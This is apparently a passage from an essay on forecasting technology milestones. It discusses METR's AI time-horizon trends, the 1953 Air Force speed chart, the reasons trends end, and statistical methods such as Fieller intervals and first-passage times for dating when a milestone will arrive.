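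Comparing two twelve-month periods can show that the rate changed, but telling a single jump from a continuing climb takes at least a third period. Cotra also describes an opposing effect, in which faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold progress at its new pace. Whether the acceleration reinforces itself depends on whether AI's help or the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster. The time-horizon estimates don't show the rate climbing steadily, since November's doubling time of 110 days is longer than January's 89 days for models since 2024, though the tasks changed in between.

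The time horizon could also bend upward for a reason that has little to do with research speed. METR accepted in January that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, so the measure should eventually grow faster than exponentially, though it added that there was little data on how sharply. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that time horizons can become infinite even if other measures of intelligence do not. A sharp rise in the time horizon therefore would not by itself show that other measures of AI are rising as sharply.

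### The S-curve for time horizons

The fourth reading is that growth is about to level off. METR calls an S-curve a poor fit because it sees no sign of a slowdown and small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, replied in February that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. By their account, METR's original paper had tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data up to November 2025 and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

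Ge and colleagues' curve typically missed the measured horizons by about five minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours their curve because they fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm. Measured in minutes, predicting a tenth of GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon is a smaller error than missing a two-hour horizon by five minutes, so the latest few models largely determined the curve. The confidence interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and a curve that passes within five minutes of such uncertain points is probably following noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they had no held-out data.

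They also proposed a mechanism in their second model, where an AI's time horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first and flattens only after the last component has passed its inflection point. But the product grows more slowly as each component levels off, so a constant growth rate requires new components to keep arriving. They dated the inflection point of basic ability to November 2024 and that of reasoning to June 2026. This model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

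Later results went against both versions. The first curve's midpoint was in June 2025, when the horizon was around 100 minutes. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its midpoint value, so this curve could not rise much above 200 minutes, or about 3.4 hours. Seven weeks before the preprint appeared, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, although the interval was wide enough to include that ceiling. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. The second curve should level off at around 11 hours, since its midpoint is in June 2026, when METR's seven-month trend would have reached about half that. By November, AI models were finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, and Newsroom America reported that METR still found exponential improvement on tasks whose results a program can check.

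These results refute two particular S-curves, but one with a later ceiling would fit the record so far just as well as a curve with no ceiling. Ge and colleagues called their S-curve a plausible alternative, not a forecast. Refitting an S-curve to the newer data will probably give a later midpoint and a higher ceiling, as often happens when a series is still in its exponential phase.

### Rules for choosing

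The best protection against a misleading fit is to hold out recent data, fit each candidate curve to the earlier data, and check how well it predicts what was held out. We can run a rough version of this test on the time horizon. The table starts from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Opus 4.5 in January 2026 and projects the horizon one year past the model's release, using each of that month's doubling times. It also includes the ceiling of the simple S-curve.

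| Trend | Horizon implied for late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025 | at most 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 91 hours |

The reported working week, about 40 hours, is closest to the 131-day trend. It clearly rules out the S-curve but only weakly distinguishes between the exponentials. The uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate could shift all three projections by a factor of about two either way, and METR's newest tasks are not the ones it used in January. Cotra made a similar forecast in advance. In January she noted that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, because growth might have sped up. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

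If a forecaster adjusts a curve after seeing how well it predicts held-out data, those data have become part of the fit, and only new data can test the curve again.

Forecasters should be especially suspicious of breaks in a trend, because each one adds two parameters, a date and a new growth rate, and a curve with a break every year or two can fit almost anything. METR's January fit had only 11 record-setting models on the revised tasks, so by the BIC's standard a break is worth including only if it makes those data more than 11 times as likely. A forecaster who accepts one break should also expect more. Nagy and colleagues ask how we know that a trend that has changed once won't change again. One break in seven years suggests, very crudely, an even chance of another in the next five.

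When two curves fit the data equally well, a mechanism proposed to explain the trend can sometimes help decide between them, but it adds very little unless it predicts something besides the shape of the curve. If AI research is accelerating because AI does more of it, the speed-up should be largest at the companies that use AI most heavily, and it should fade if those companies lose access to AI. If a new training method caused the speed-up, growth should slow as spending on that method levels off.

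When several curves remain plausible, as often happens, the forecaster should keep them all and give each a weight. The initial weights can be proportional to e^(−BIC/2), so BIC scores of 100, 101 and 102 give about 51%, 31% and 19%. The forecaster should then adjust the weights for how believable the mechanism behind each curve is, which BIC does not measure.

If the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, and the present horizon is 40 hours, the gap is 5.6 doublings. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, closing it takes 20 months. It takes 16 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 26 months if each is 10% longer, and 39 months if doublings immediately return to seven months. With a weight of 40% on the constant rate and 20% on each of the other three cases, the chance of reaching the milestone within two years is 60%, before allowing for error in the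 horizon or the growth rates.

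## Why a trend gives a date but does not show that the milestone is possible

People who trust trend curves often cite the US Air Force's 1953 speed chart, which forecast orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, about when the chart predicted. Engineers had already shown by other means that satellites were possible, and the chart added only a date. The same curve, extended further, also gave a date for travel at the speed of light, which no vehicle can reach.

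### Where the speed curve came from

G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, gave an early account of the chart in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He wrote that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the curve to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. They projected that vehicles would reach orbital speed in late 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth, shortly afterwards.

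Stine was well placed to know, because he worked closely with a former chief of that office. But *PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996) dates his article to May 1961, three and a half years after Sputnik. Damien Broderick retold the story in *The Spike*, and Kevin Kelly quoted Broderick in The Technium. The chart that Kelly shows seems, from its file name, to come from a 1972 work by Joseph Martino, a writer on forecasting. All these accounts date from after the launch. A forecast made public only after it has come true deserves less credit than one recorded beforehand, because few people retell forecasts that missed.

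The date is also hard to get from aircraft records alone. The official record in 1953 was 1,215 km/h. Sputnik travelled at 18,000 miles an hour, according to Air Force Magazine (2007), or about 29,000 km/h, which is 24 times as fast, or 4.6 doublings. Between 1905, when the Wright brothers reached 60 km/h, and 1953, the record doubled about once every 11 years. At that rate, aircraft would have reached orbital speed in about 2004, or in the mid-1980s if the trend starts from the first flight in 1903. The curve could reach orbital speed by 1957 only if it bent sharply upward or included rockets, and Stine did allow for plotting unmanned vehicles. Germany's V-2 rocket had flown at nearly five times the speed of sound in 1944, about a fifth of orbital speed.

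Kelly is wrong to claim that in 1953 none of the technology for such journeys existed and that only the curve suggested they were possible. In 1945 a US Navy officer calculated that clusters and stages of large V-2-type rockets could put a satellite into orbit. Less than a year later, RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) presented a design for a 500-pound payload about 300 miles up. In 1948 a group of civilian scientists advising the Defense Department judged that a satellite had clearly been shown to be technically feasible.

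A calculation shows why they could be so confident. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its starting weight divided by its weight without propellant. The V-2's exhaust speed was roughly 2 km a second, and a low orbit needs about 8. Ignoring air resistance and gravity, a single rocket would have to start at e⁴, or 55, times its empty weight. Nobody could build a rocket like that, because 98% of its weight would be propellant. But if four stages each add 2 km a second and then drop away, propellant need only make up 63% of the weight that each stage has to move, which is less than the V-2's share of about 70%.

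The scientists of 1948 nevertheless recommended waiting, because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had shown a use for a satellite that justified its cost. The wait ended in July 1955, when the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, as NASA's *Vanguard* recounts. One reason for holding that event in 1957 and 1958 was that sunspots would then be at their maximum. Sputnik went up three months after the Geophysical Year began. The chart's date was right, but the launch came when it did partly because of the sunspot cycle, which the chart did not include.

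### The same curve after 1957

Stine extended the curve, which bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", if not sooner. He admitted that he had no idea how, since a trend curve does not show how something will happen. But he used the date as evidence that the event was possible, reasoning that if the curve was right, a breakthrough in propulsion must be on its way.

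A curve that becomes infinite in 1982 must pass the speed of light before then. Light travels at 1.08 billion km/h, which is 15.2 doublings above orbital speed. Top speed doubled 4.6 times in the roughly four years between the 1953 aircraft record and orbit. At that pace, another 15.2 doublings would take 13 years, and top speed would reach the speed of light in about 1971.

Later extrapolations gave later dates for reaching light speed. In The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, Kelly describes a slide by George Whitesides, then head of Virgin Galactic, that projects reaching it by 2060 if tenfold gains in speed resume. The Lifeboat Foundation's rough fit to records up to 2006 gives a date in the 2150s.

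| Basis of the extrapolation | Date for the speed of light |
|---|---|
| Pace needed to reach orbit by 1957, continued | about 1971 |
| Stine's curve | before 1982 |
| Whitesides's slide, if tenfold gains resume | by 2060 |
| Lifeboat Foundation's fit | 2150s |

Relativity rules out all of these dates, which span almost two centuries, because no object with mass can reach the speed of light. Even getting close takes enormous energy. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, estimated that a 100-ton ship moving at 99.99% of light speed would have energy equal to more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million megatons, which is still impractical. Stine had expected energy to be no obstacle because he projected from his energy curve that each person would have the output of the Sun by 1981.

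The actual records soon flattened. Apollo 10 carried three people at 24,790 miles an hour in 1969, 1.4 times Sputnik's speed, and that record still stood 37 years later, according to Foresight for Development's *2050 and the Future of Transportation*. The New Horizons probe left Earth in 2006 at 57,600 km/h, a single doubling of Sputnik's speed in 48 years. Probes falling towards the Sun have gone much faster, but still at less than a thousandth of the speed of light, and the Sun's gravity supplied most of that speed.

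Nobody could have found the speed-of-light limit in the speed data. The ceiling of an S-curve becomes detectable only when values reach a sizeable share of it, and Sputnik travelled at 0.003% of the speed of light. Crewed speeds then stopped rising at 0.004%, so something other than relativity must have limited them.

### Four ways to miss the milestone

The most familiar way for a trend to fail is by running into a limit. Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes per second, grew exponentially for decades until it hit a physical limit in 2004, because faster chips could no longer shed their heat. Rieber notes in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Kurzweil's 2005 book projected the growth to 2016 from an industry plan, and that actual speeds fell well short.

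Limits can also be economic. By Kelly's account, US railway track doubled every decade for the 60 years up to 1890. Another century at that rate would have produced hundreds of millions of kilometres of track, and even 200 million would be 20 kilometres for every square kilometre of the country. The actual total was under 400,000 kilometres, because there was no need for a railway to every house.

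A trend can also reach the level expected for a milestone while something else the milestone requires is missing. Stine estimated that the brain had four billion neural circuits, expected computers to have as many by 1970, and asked whether such machines would think. His measure covered only the number of components, not how to organise them or what program to run. Single chips passed four billion transistors in the 2010s, but that alone did not make them think, so even an exact forecast of the count would have been a bad forecast of thinking machines.

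Sometimes the measure does not track the milestone. On Stine's curve for life expectancy, anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. But much of the earlier rise came from fewer deaths in infancy and childhood, which raises the average without making old people live longer. AI benchmark scores may also be a poor measure of how well AI does ordinary work. Using the wrong measure can also make a forecaster too pessimistic. Someone who dated computing milestones by clock speed would have given up in 2004, yet Rieber found that computations per dollar kept growing exponentially, as manufacturers put several processors on one chip.

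Finally, a trend may end because people stop trying to extend it. This is probably the main reason crewed speed levelled off after Apollo. Going faster than a return from the Moon requires a reason to go farther than the Moon, and no government paid for such a trip. The Space Review contrasts spaceflight with chips, which became cheaper while demand for processing information was enormous. Demand for orbit has been weaker because alternatives on the ground and in the air, such as optical fibre, do some of the same jobs.

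Each of these failures needs a different check. Physics and cost estimates can reveal a limit in advance, and a survey of the parts still needed can reveal a missing component. To judge whether the effort will last, the forecaster needs to know who is paying for it and what they expect to get.

### The case for trusting long trends

The best argument for inferring from a trend that a milestone is possible is that some trends have continued after the technologies that began them were replaced. Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar spans electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. *Moores law over 125 years* (2023) argues that customers buy speed and storage, not transistors, so the trend in speed and storage can continue when one kind of component reaches its limit. On this view, a forecaster in 1940 could have been right to expect far better computers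 without knowing about the transistor. Many technologies show similar regularity. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) observes that products with different makers and designs often fall close to a single curve.

Experts who see no way forward have also been wrong repeatedly. Kelly reports that in 1978 IBM scientists expected Moore's law to last ten more years, and in 1988 they again expected ten more. Moore expected it to end at features of 250 nanometres, which the industry passed in 1997. According to the introduction to Stine's article, *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion in early 1958, after Sputnik, and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. It happened in 1961. When *Look* asked again in January 1960, the experts expected people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Both forecasts were right, so in this case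 two more years of watching actual rockets were enough to correct the experts.

If a trend has lasted *n* doublings and we are equally likely to be looking at any point in its life, the chance that it lasts at least *k* more is *n*/(*n* + *k*). Kelly counted at least 25 doublings for chips, which gives an 83% chance of five more and an even chance of another 25. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a technology, but it isn't enough on its own because it ignores physical limits. Top speed doubled about 11.4 times between the Wright brothers and Sputnik, so the formula gives a 43% chance of the 15.2 further doublings needed to reach the speed of light, which no object with mass can reach.

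Stine had also argued from successive technologies, noting that horses, ships, trains and aeroplanes had each levelled off and that something faster had followed every time. Broderick objects that such a curve only links several unrelated histories. That objection applies equally to Kurzweil's computers, so it cannot by itself explain why the trend in computing continued and the trend in speed did not. Kelly offers a better explanation, that lasting exponential trends mostly involve making things smaller. Smaller transistors were cheaper and faster and used less power. But a vehicle's kinetic energy at ordinary speeds rises with the square of its speed, so each doubling of speed needs four times as much energy, and ten doublings need about a million times as much.

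A long trend is good evidence that the next few doublings are possible, if whatever made the earlier ones possible still operates. It is much weaker evidence that a milestone many doublings away is possible. The examples are also a favourable sample, because Kelly went looking for exponential progress. Kelly remarks that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady.

### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

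A trend may continue partly because people plan around it. In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap of what chip-making had to achieve and by when. Making smaller features requires new masks, coatings and machines from many companies at once. A supplier has no buyers yet if it is ready before the others, and loses customers if it is late. The roadmap gave them all the same timetable. Kelly quotes Raj Gupta, who ran the chemical company Rohm and Haas, as saying that it specified how new materials had to perform and by what date. The historian David Brock says that the roadmap turned Moore's law into "a self-fulfilling prophecy", and Moore used the same phrase.

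Targets changed the pace in other fields as well. IBM raised the storage density of its hard disks by about 25% a year for three and a half decades, doubling it about every three years. In 1990, under pressure from faster-improving competitors, it set a target of 60% a year, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling each year. The Air Force officers also meant their curve to change what the Air Force did. The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) made it a principle of forecasting that the timing of future achievements "need not be viewed passively".

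But belief cannot be the whole explanation. Magnetic storage began its exponential growth in 1956, long before the trend was called a law, and computing per dollar was improving decades before Moore. A target also cannot remove a physical limit. After 2004, clock speeds fell short of the projections in the 2002 edition of the semiconductor industry's international roadmap, even though the companies involved had strong reasons to meet them. A roadmap can bring a milestone forward by directing money and engineers at problems that have solutions. It adds to the evidence for feasibility mainly when it identifies those solutions.

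### Separating whether from when

A forecaster can keep feasibility and timing apart by estimating them separately:

**P(by *t*) = *p* × *F*(*t*)**

Here *p* is the probability that people will ever reach the milestone, and *F*(*t*) is the probability that they reach it by date *t* if they ever do. *F* comes from the fitted trend and its errors. A permanent loss of interest lowers *p*, as does a law of physics that rules out the milestone. A delay changes only *F*. For example, floods closed disk factories in Thailand in 2011 and prices rose, which delayed every milestone for cheap storage but did not make any of them less likely to be reached eventually.

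Splitting the forecast into *p* and *F* also changes the median date. If *p* is 0.8, the overall chance that the milestone has arrived is only 40% at the median of *F*. It reaches 50% when *F* reaches 62.5%, and it never exceeds 80%.

It also shows what to conclude when a milestone is late. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and the date by which *F* reaches 90% passes without an arrival. Imagine 1,000 forecasts like this one. In 800 the milestone is reachable, and in 720 of those it has arrived by the date. That leaves 80 in which it is reachable but late. In the other 200 it is unreachable. A forecaster still waiting must be in one of these 280 cases, and 80 of 280 is 0.29. In general, the new probability is

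***p*′ = *p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*) = 0.8 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.72) = 0.08 / 0.28 = 0.29**

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, where it multiplies the odds that the milestone is reachable by 1 − *F*. If *F* is 0.9, odds of 4 to 1 become 0.4 to 1.

| Initial *p* | After the date when *F* = 50% | After *F* = 90% | After *F* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
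| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The rule assumes that *F* is correct, but a late milestone is also evidence that *F* put the arrival too early. A forecaster who is too sure of the timing will therefore give up on a possible technology too soon. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to a fast trend, with a 90% chance of arrival by the date, and a slow one, with a 30% chance. The average *F* is then 60%, and when the date passes without the milestone, *p* falls only from 0.8 to 0.62. If the milestone is reachable, the probability that the slow trend is correct rises from 50% to 88%.

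When a forecast date passes without the milestone, the measure's current level helps explain why. If the measure has fallen behind its trend, the obvious conclusion is that progress is slower than expected. If it has already reached the level set for the milestone, slow growth in the measure no longer explains why the milestone hasn't arrived. Either that level was too low or the measure omits something the milestone needs.

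### What bears on *p*

If the laws of physics forbid a milestone, it is impossible however steep the trend. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein applied this principle in 1952. According to Black Gate, he expected human achievement to follow an ever steeper curve, but he still listed faster-than-light travel among the things that would not come soon, if ever. Experts' failure to see a way forward deserves much less weight, as the repeated premature predictions of the end of Moore's law show. Forecasters should therefore ask whether a sceptic is citing a law of nature or the current state of engineering.

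If no physical law forbids the milestone, a working prototype is the next best evidence that it is possible. The evidence is stronger the closer the prototype comes to the required level by the same mechanism. The V-2 reached a fifth of orbital speed, and engineers could calculate how staging would make up the difference. The fastest jet aircraft of 1953 was more recent, but it was weak evidence that orbit was possible because jets need air.

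If a prototype as good as this one is three times as likely to exist when the milestone is reachable as when it isn't, its existence raises the odds that the milestone is reachable from 4:1 to 12:1, and *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

Examples in nature sometimes prove that an ability is physically possible. Birds proved that something heavier than air can fly, and brains prove that matter can think. Such examples don't establish whether people can build something with the same ability, or what it would cost. They also apply only to what the natural system actually does, so birds are not evidence that supersonic flight is possible.

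When there is no prototype, a forecaster can list the missing components and estimate the chance that each is solvable. LessWrong's page on technological forecasting describes how Anders Sandberg estimated dates for whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain, by analysing the technologies it would require. If a milestone needs five components, each with an independent 90% chance, the chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A second route with the same chance and no components in common raises the total to 83%. Leaving a component off the list makes the estimate too high. Multiplying the chances makes it too low when components depend on the same unsolved problem, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

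## From a fitted trend to a probability for each year

A forecaster who thinks a milestone is reachable still has to say how likely it is to arrive by each date. The usual formulas for forecast error give the likely error in the level at a chosen date, but the forecaster needs the likely error in the date when the measure reaches a chosen level, which these formulas don't give directly.

For example, a measure might double once a year and be ten doublings short of its milestone level, which puts the central crossing date ten years away. Its yearly noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the forecaster has estimated the growth rate from ten yearly changes.

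### Reading the error band sideways

If the measure follows a random walk with drift, the error formula tested on 53 technologies gives a standard error of 0.5 × √(*t* + *t*²/10) doublings after *t* years. At year ten that is 2.2 doublings, so the 90% range for the level runs from 6.3 to 13.7 doublings above today's level. Plotted for every year, these ranges form a steadily widening band around the trend line.

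A horizontal line across the chart at the milestone level gives the 90% range for the date. It meets the upper edge of the band at 7.1 years and the lower edge at 15.1 years, which are 2.9 years before the central date and 5.1 years after it. Because the measure doubles once a year, an error of 3.7 doublings would mean 3.7 years either way if the band had a constant width, but the band is narrower before year ten and wider after it.

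The same reading gives a probability for any date. If *d* is the gap in doublings, *μ* the drift, *σ* the yearly noise and *m* the number of yearly changes in the data, then

**P(by *t*) ≈ Φ((*μt* − *d*) / √(*σ*²*t* + *σ*²*t*²/*m*))**

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For year eight, the bracket is −2/1.90, or −1.05, and the probability is 15%. It is 31% for year nine, 50% for year ten and 66% for year eleven. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the chance of arrival in a single year, which is 17% for the ninth year, 19% for the tenth and 16% for the eleventh.

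### Fieller's interval for a regression

For a trend regression, statisticians call this problem inverse prediction or calibration. It means using a fitted line to work back from a value on the vertical axis to the corresponding point on the horizontal axis. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban's *investr* describes software for the task and illustrates it with 14 crystals that grew for different lengths of time. The fitted line reaches an average weight of 8 grams at 15.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 14.7 to 17.2 hours.

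The estimated date is the gap between the milestone level and the fitted line's present height, divided by the slope. Both are uncertain, so the date is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The statistician Fieller worked out an exact interval for such ratios in a series of papers from 1932 onwards. Applied to a regression on *n* values, it is

***D* + [(*D* − *t̄*)*g* ± (*qs*/*μ*) × √((*D* − *t̄*)²/*S* + (1 − *g*)(1 + 1/*n*))] / (1 − *g*)**

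with *g* = *q*²*s*²/(*μ*²*S*). Here *D* is the estimated date, *t̄* the average date in the data, *s* the scatter around the line and *S* the sum of the squared distances of the data's dates from *t̄*. The multiplier *q* comes from Student's *t* distribution and is 1.83 for a 90% interval with eleven values. The 1 in (1 + 1/*n*) allows for scatter in the year of the crossing. Leaving it out gives an interval for when the trend line itself reaches the level, as in the crystal example.

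With eleven yearly values and a scatter of half a doubling, the example's 90% interval is 8.5 to 11.7 years. This is less than half as wide as the random walk's interval, because all deviations from the line are temporary in the regression model. Random walks have forecast technology costs better on average, so the wider interval is the safer default.

The quantity *g* measures how poorly the data determine the slope. It is the square of the ratio of the slope's margin of error to the slope. In the example, *g* is below 0.01 and barely matters. But suppose a young technology has only five yearly values, with the same scatter and a fitted growth of 0.3 doublings a year. A milestone ten doublings above the line's current value is then 33 years away on the central estimate. The slope's margin of error is 0.37, which is larger than the slope, so *g* is 1.5.

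Fieller's formula now gives two separate ranges, one with every date more than 13.6 years from now and the other with every date more than 149 years ago. The past dates come from falling trends, on which the measure was at the milestone level long ago and has declined since. As a forecast, the result is a wait of at least 13.6 years, with no upper limit. On the chart, the upper edge of the band reaches the milestone level after 13.6 years, and the lower edge never does. If neither edge crosses the level, the interval contains every date, so the data don't narrow down the timing.

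Many forecasters would instead use the delta method, which approximates the curved relation between slope and date by a straight line. It always gives a finite, symmetric interval, which here runs from 11 years ago to 77 years from now. Always giving a finite interval is a fault when the slope is this uncertain. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) explains that if a method cannot produce unbounded limits for a ratio, its actual coverage can fall arbitrarily far below its stated confidence level.

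Greenwell and Schubert Kabban note that the estimated date has no finite mean or variance, because the estimated slope can come arbitrarily close to zero. In a simulation, a few runs with nearly flat trends can therefore dominate the average date, though they have little effect on the median.

### First passage of a random walk

Engineers who study wear have long defined failure as the point when a measurement crosses a threshold. A tyre becomes unsafe when its tread falls below a set depth, and a laser in a telephone network fails when it needs 10% more current to give the same light. In such models, each unit follows its own random path and fails when that path first crosses the threshold. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, warn that different thresholds on the same paths can give "wildly different" distributions of failure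 times. The same mathematics applies to a technology that improves until it reaches a milestone.

The time at which a random walk with drift first reaches a level is its *first-passage time*. For a continuous walk with a known positive drift, this time follows an *inverse Gaussian* distribution, with

**mean = *d*/*μ* and variance = *dσ*²/*μ*³**

The walk needs about *d*/*μ* years to cover the gap, and noise adds *σ*² to the variance of the level each year, for a total of *σ*²*d*/*μ*. Dividing by *μ*² converts squared doublings into squared years and gives the variance of the arrival time, *σ*²*d*/*μ*³. In the example, the mean is 10 years and the variance is 2.5, so noise alone gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 years.

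Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, give the full distribution for a process that falls to a boundary. They mention its use for strikes, where the process is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when it reaches zero. With the sign of the drift reversed for a measure that rises, the formula is

**P(by *t*) = Φ((*μt* − *d*)/(*σ*√*t*)) + e^(2*dμ*/*σ*²) × Φ(−(*μt* + *d*)/(*σ*√*t*))**

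The first term is the chance that the measure is above the milestone level at time *t*. The second is the chance that it crossed earlier and has since fallen back. At year ten, the two terms are 50% and 3%, so the median first crossing comes about six weeks before year ten. The second term belongs in a forecast of when someone first achieves something, but not in a forecast of whether solar panels will be below a certain price in 2035, because the price could fall below that level and rise again before then.

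If the drift points away from the milestone, the measure may never cross. Lee and Whitmore give the chance that it ever does as e^(−2*d*|*μ*|/*σ*²). Suppose the measure is one doubling short, declines by 0.1 doublings a year on average and has the usual noise. The chance that it ever crosses is then e^(−0.8), or 45%. For a milestone ten doublings away, the chance is 0.03%. With zero drift, the measure is certain to cross eventually, but the average wait is infinite.

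These formulas treat the drift as known. In the example, the forecaster estimated it from ten changes, with a standard error of 0.5/√10, or 0.16 doublings a year. Over a ten-year wait, this adds another 1.6 years of uncertainty, and the two sources together give about 2.2 years. *Reliability assessment model for multiple stress factors accelerated degradation test* (Huang, Tang and Feng, 2025) gives an exact formula for a random walk whose drift is itself normally distributed. The formula's main term has the same form as the probability read from the error band. The paper's simpler formula for the mean lifetime assumes almost no chance of a zero or negative drift, so it would fail for the young technology with five data points.

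### Where the uncertainty in the date comes from

The forecaster may also be unsure of the milestone level. *On competing risk and degradation processes* treats an unknown threshold as a random quantity, which turns the distribution of crossing times into a mixture of inverse Gaussians, one for each possible threshold. Suppose that the standard deviation of the level is a factor of ten, or *v* = 3.3 doublings, either way. The variance of the date is then approximately

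**(*σ*²*d*/*μ* + *σ*²*d*²/(*mμ*²) + *v*²) / *μ*²**

The terms inside the bracket come from noise, the slope and the milestone level. In the example they are 2.5, 2.5 and 11, which add up to 16, so the standard deviation is about 4 years. The table adds one source of uncertainty at a time and gives approximate probabilities of arrival.

| Sources included | Standard deviation | By year 5 | By year 8 | By year 10 | By year 12 | By year 15 | 90% range |
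|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.6 years | under 0.1% | 8% | 50% | 88% | 99.5% | 7.7–13.0 years |
| Noise and slope | 2.2 years | under 0.1% | 15% | 50% | 78% | 95% | 7.1–15.1 years |
| Noise, slope and milestone level | 4.0 years | 8% | 30% | 50% | 68% | 87% | 4.2–18.0 years |

All three ranges extend further to the late side, which a standard deviation alone doesn't show. One reason is that slow paths have more time to pick up noise. Another is that the arrival time is calculated by dividing by the drift. If the drift is 0.3 higher than estimated, ten doublings take 7.7 years, 2.3 years less than forecast. If it is 0.3 lower, they take 14.3 years, 4.3 years more than forecast.

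The main source of uncertainty depends on the size of the gap. The next table varies only the gap and shows the standard deviation, in years, that each source would cause by itself. The total standard deviation is smaller than the sum of the individual ones because the variances add.

| Doublings to the milestone | Noise | Slope | Milestone level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
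| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

This breakdown shows where more research would help. At ten doublings, twenty years of data instead of ten would reduce the total only from 4.0 years to 3.8. Narrowing the range for the milestone level from a factor of ten to a factor of three would reduce it to 2.7 years. At forty doublings, a longer record would help far more.

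The figures also assume that each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond needed autocorrelated shocks to match their forecast errors. With that autocorrelation, the combined uncertainty from noise and slope would rise from 2.2 years to 3.0, and the total from 4.0 to 4.5.

### Moving targets and rival routes

Sometimes the milestone level also changes over time, as when it is the price of a competing product. Farmer and Lafond considered a case in which solar modules cost three times as much as a rival technology in 2013 and their price fell by about 10% a year, while the rival's price had no trend. In the central forecast, solar becomes cheaper after 11 years, in 2024. Noise in the rival's price doesn't change that date but makes it less certain. With their parameters, the chance that solar is cheaper in 2018 is 10% if the rival's price is fixed and 18% if it is as noisy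 as solar's. The same noise lowers the chance for 2030 from 72% to 66%.

Sometimes several technologies could reach the same milestone. The milestone then arrives at the earliest of their crossing times, so Lee and Whitmore's treatment of competing causes of death applies here too. Suppose two independent routes each have a median of ten years, with uncertainty from noise and slope. The chance that at least one has succeeded by year eight is 27%, compared with 15% for a single route, and the median falls to 8.9 years. If the milestone requires both routes, the median rises to 11.3 years. If the two routes depend on the same factories or funding, their delays will tend to coincide, and both medians will be closer to ten years.

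### Simulating several curves

Simulation is easier than formulas when a forecast combines uncertain milestone levels, linked parameters and different curves. In each run, the computer picks a curve, draws its parameters and a milestone level from their probability distributions, and adds random shocks year by year until the measure crosses that level. The share of runs that cross in a given year is the probability for that year. With 10,000 runs, the random error in a probability of 5% is only about 0.2 percentage points, and the assumptions affect the result far more than the number of runs does.

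The steps can be measured in something other than calendar time. Lee and Whitmore distinguish calendar time from *running time*, such as a car's mileage, which may track wear better than the car's age does. If a technology improves with production or research spending, the forecaster can simulate that input first and then the progress it brings. A recession or a funding boom then moves the crossing date without changing how much progress each unit of input produces.

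Suppose the forecaster gives a weight of 50% to the exponential in the example and 25% each to an accelerating and a slowing curve. All three start at one doubling a year. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before on the accelerating curve, which is hyperbolic, and 10% more on the slowing curve. Without any uncertainty, the accelerating curve reaches ten doublings after 6.5 years, the exponential after 10 and the slowing curve after 15.9. The table gives approximate probabilities after including noise and uncertainty in the slope and the milestone level.

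| Reached by | Accelerating | Exponential | Slowing | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 19% | 8% | 5% | 10% |
| Year 8 | 82% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Year 10 | 97% | 50% | 23% | 55% |
| Year 12 | 99% | 68% | 32% | 67% |
| Year 15 | over 99% | 87% | 46% | 80% |
| Year 20 | over 99% | 97% | 64% | 90% |
| Year 30 | over 99% | over 99% | 84% | 96% |

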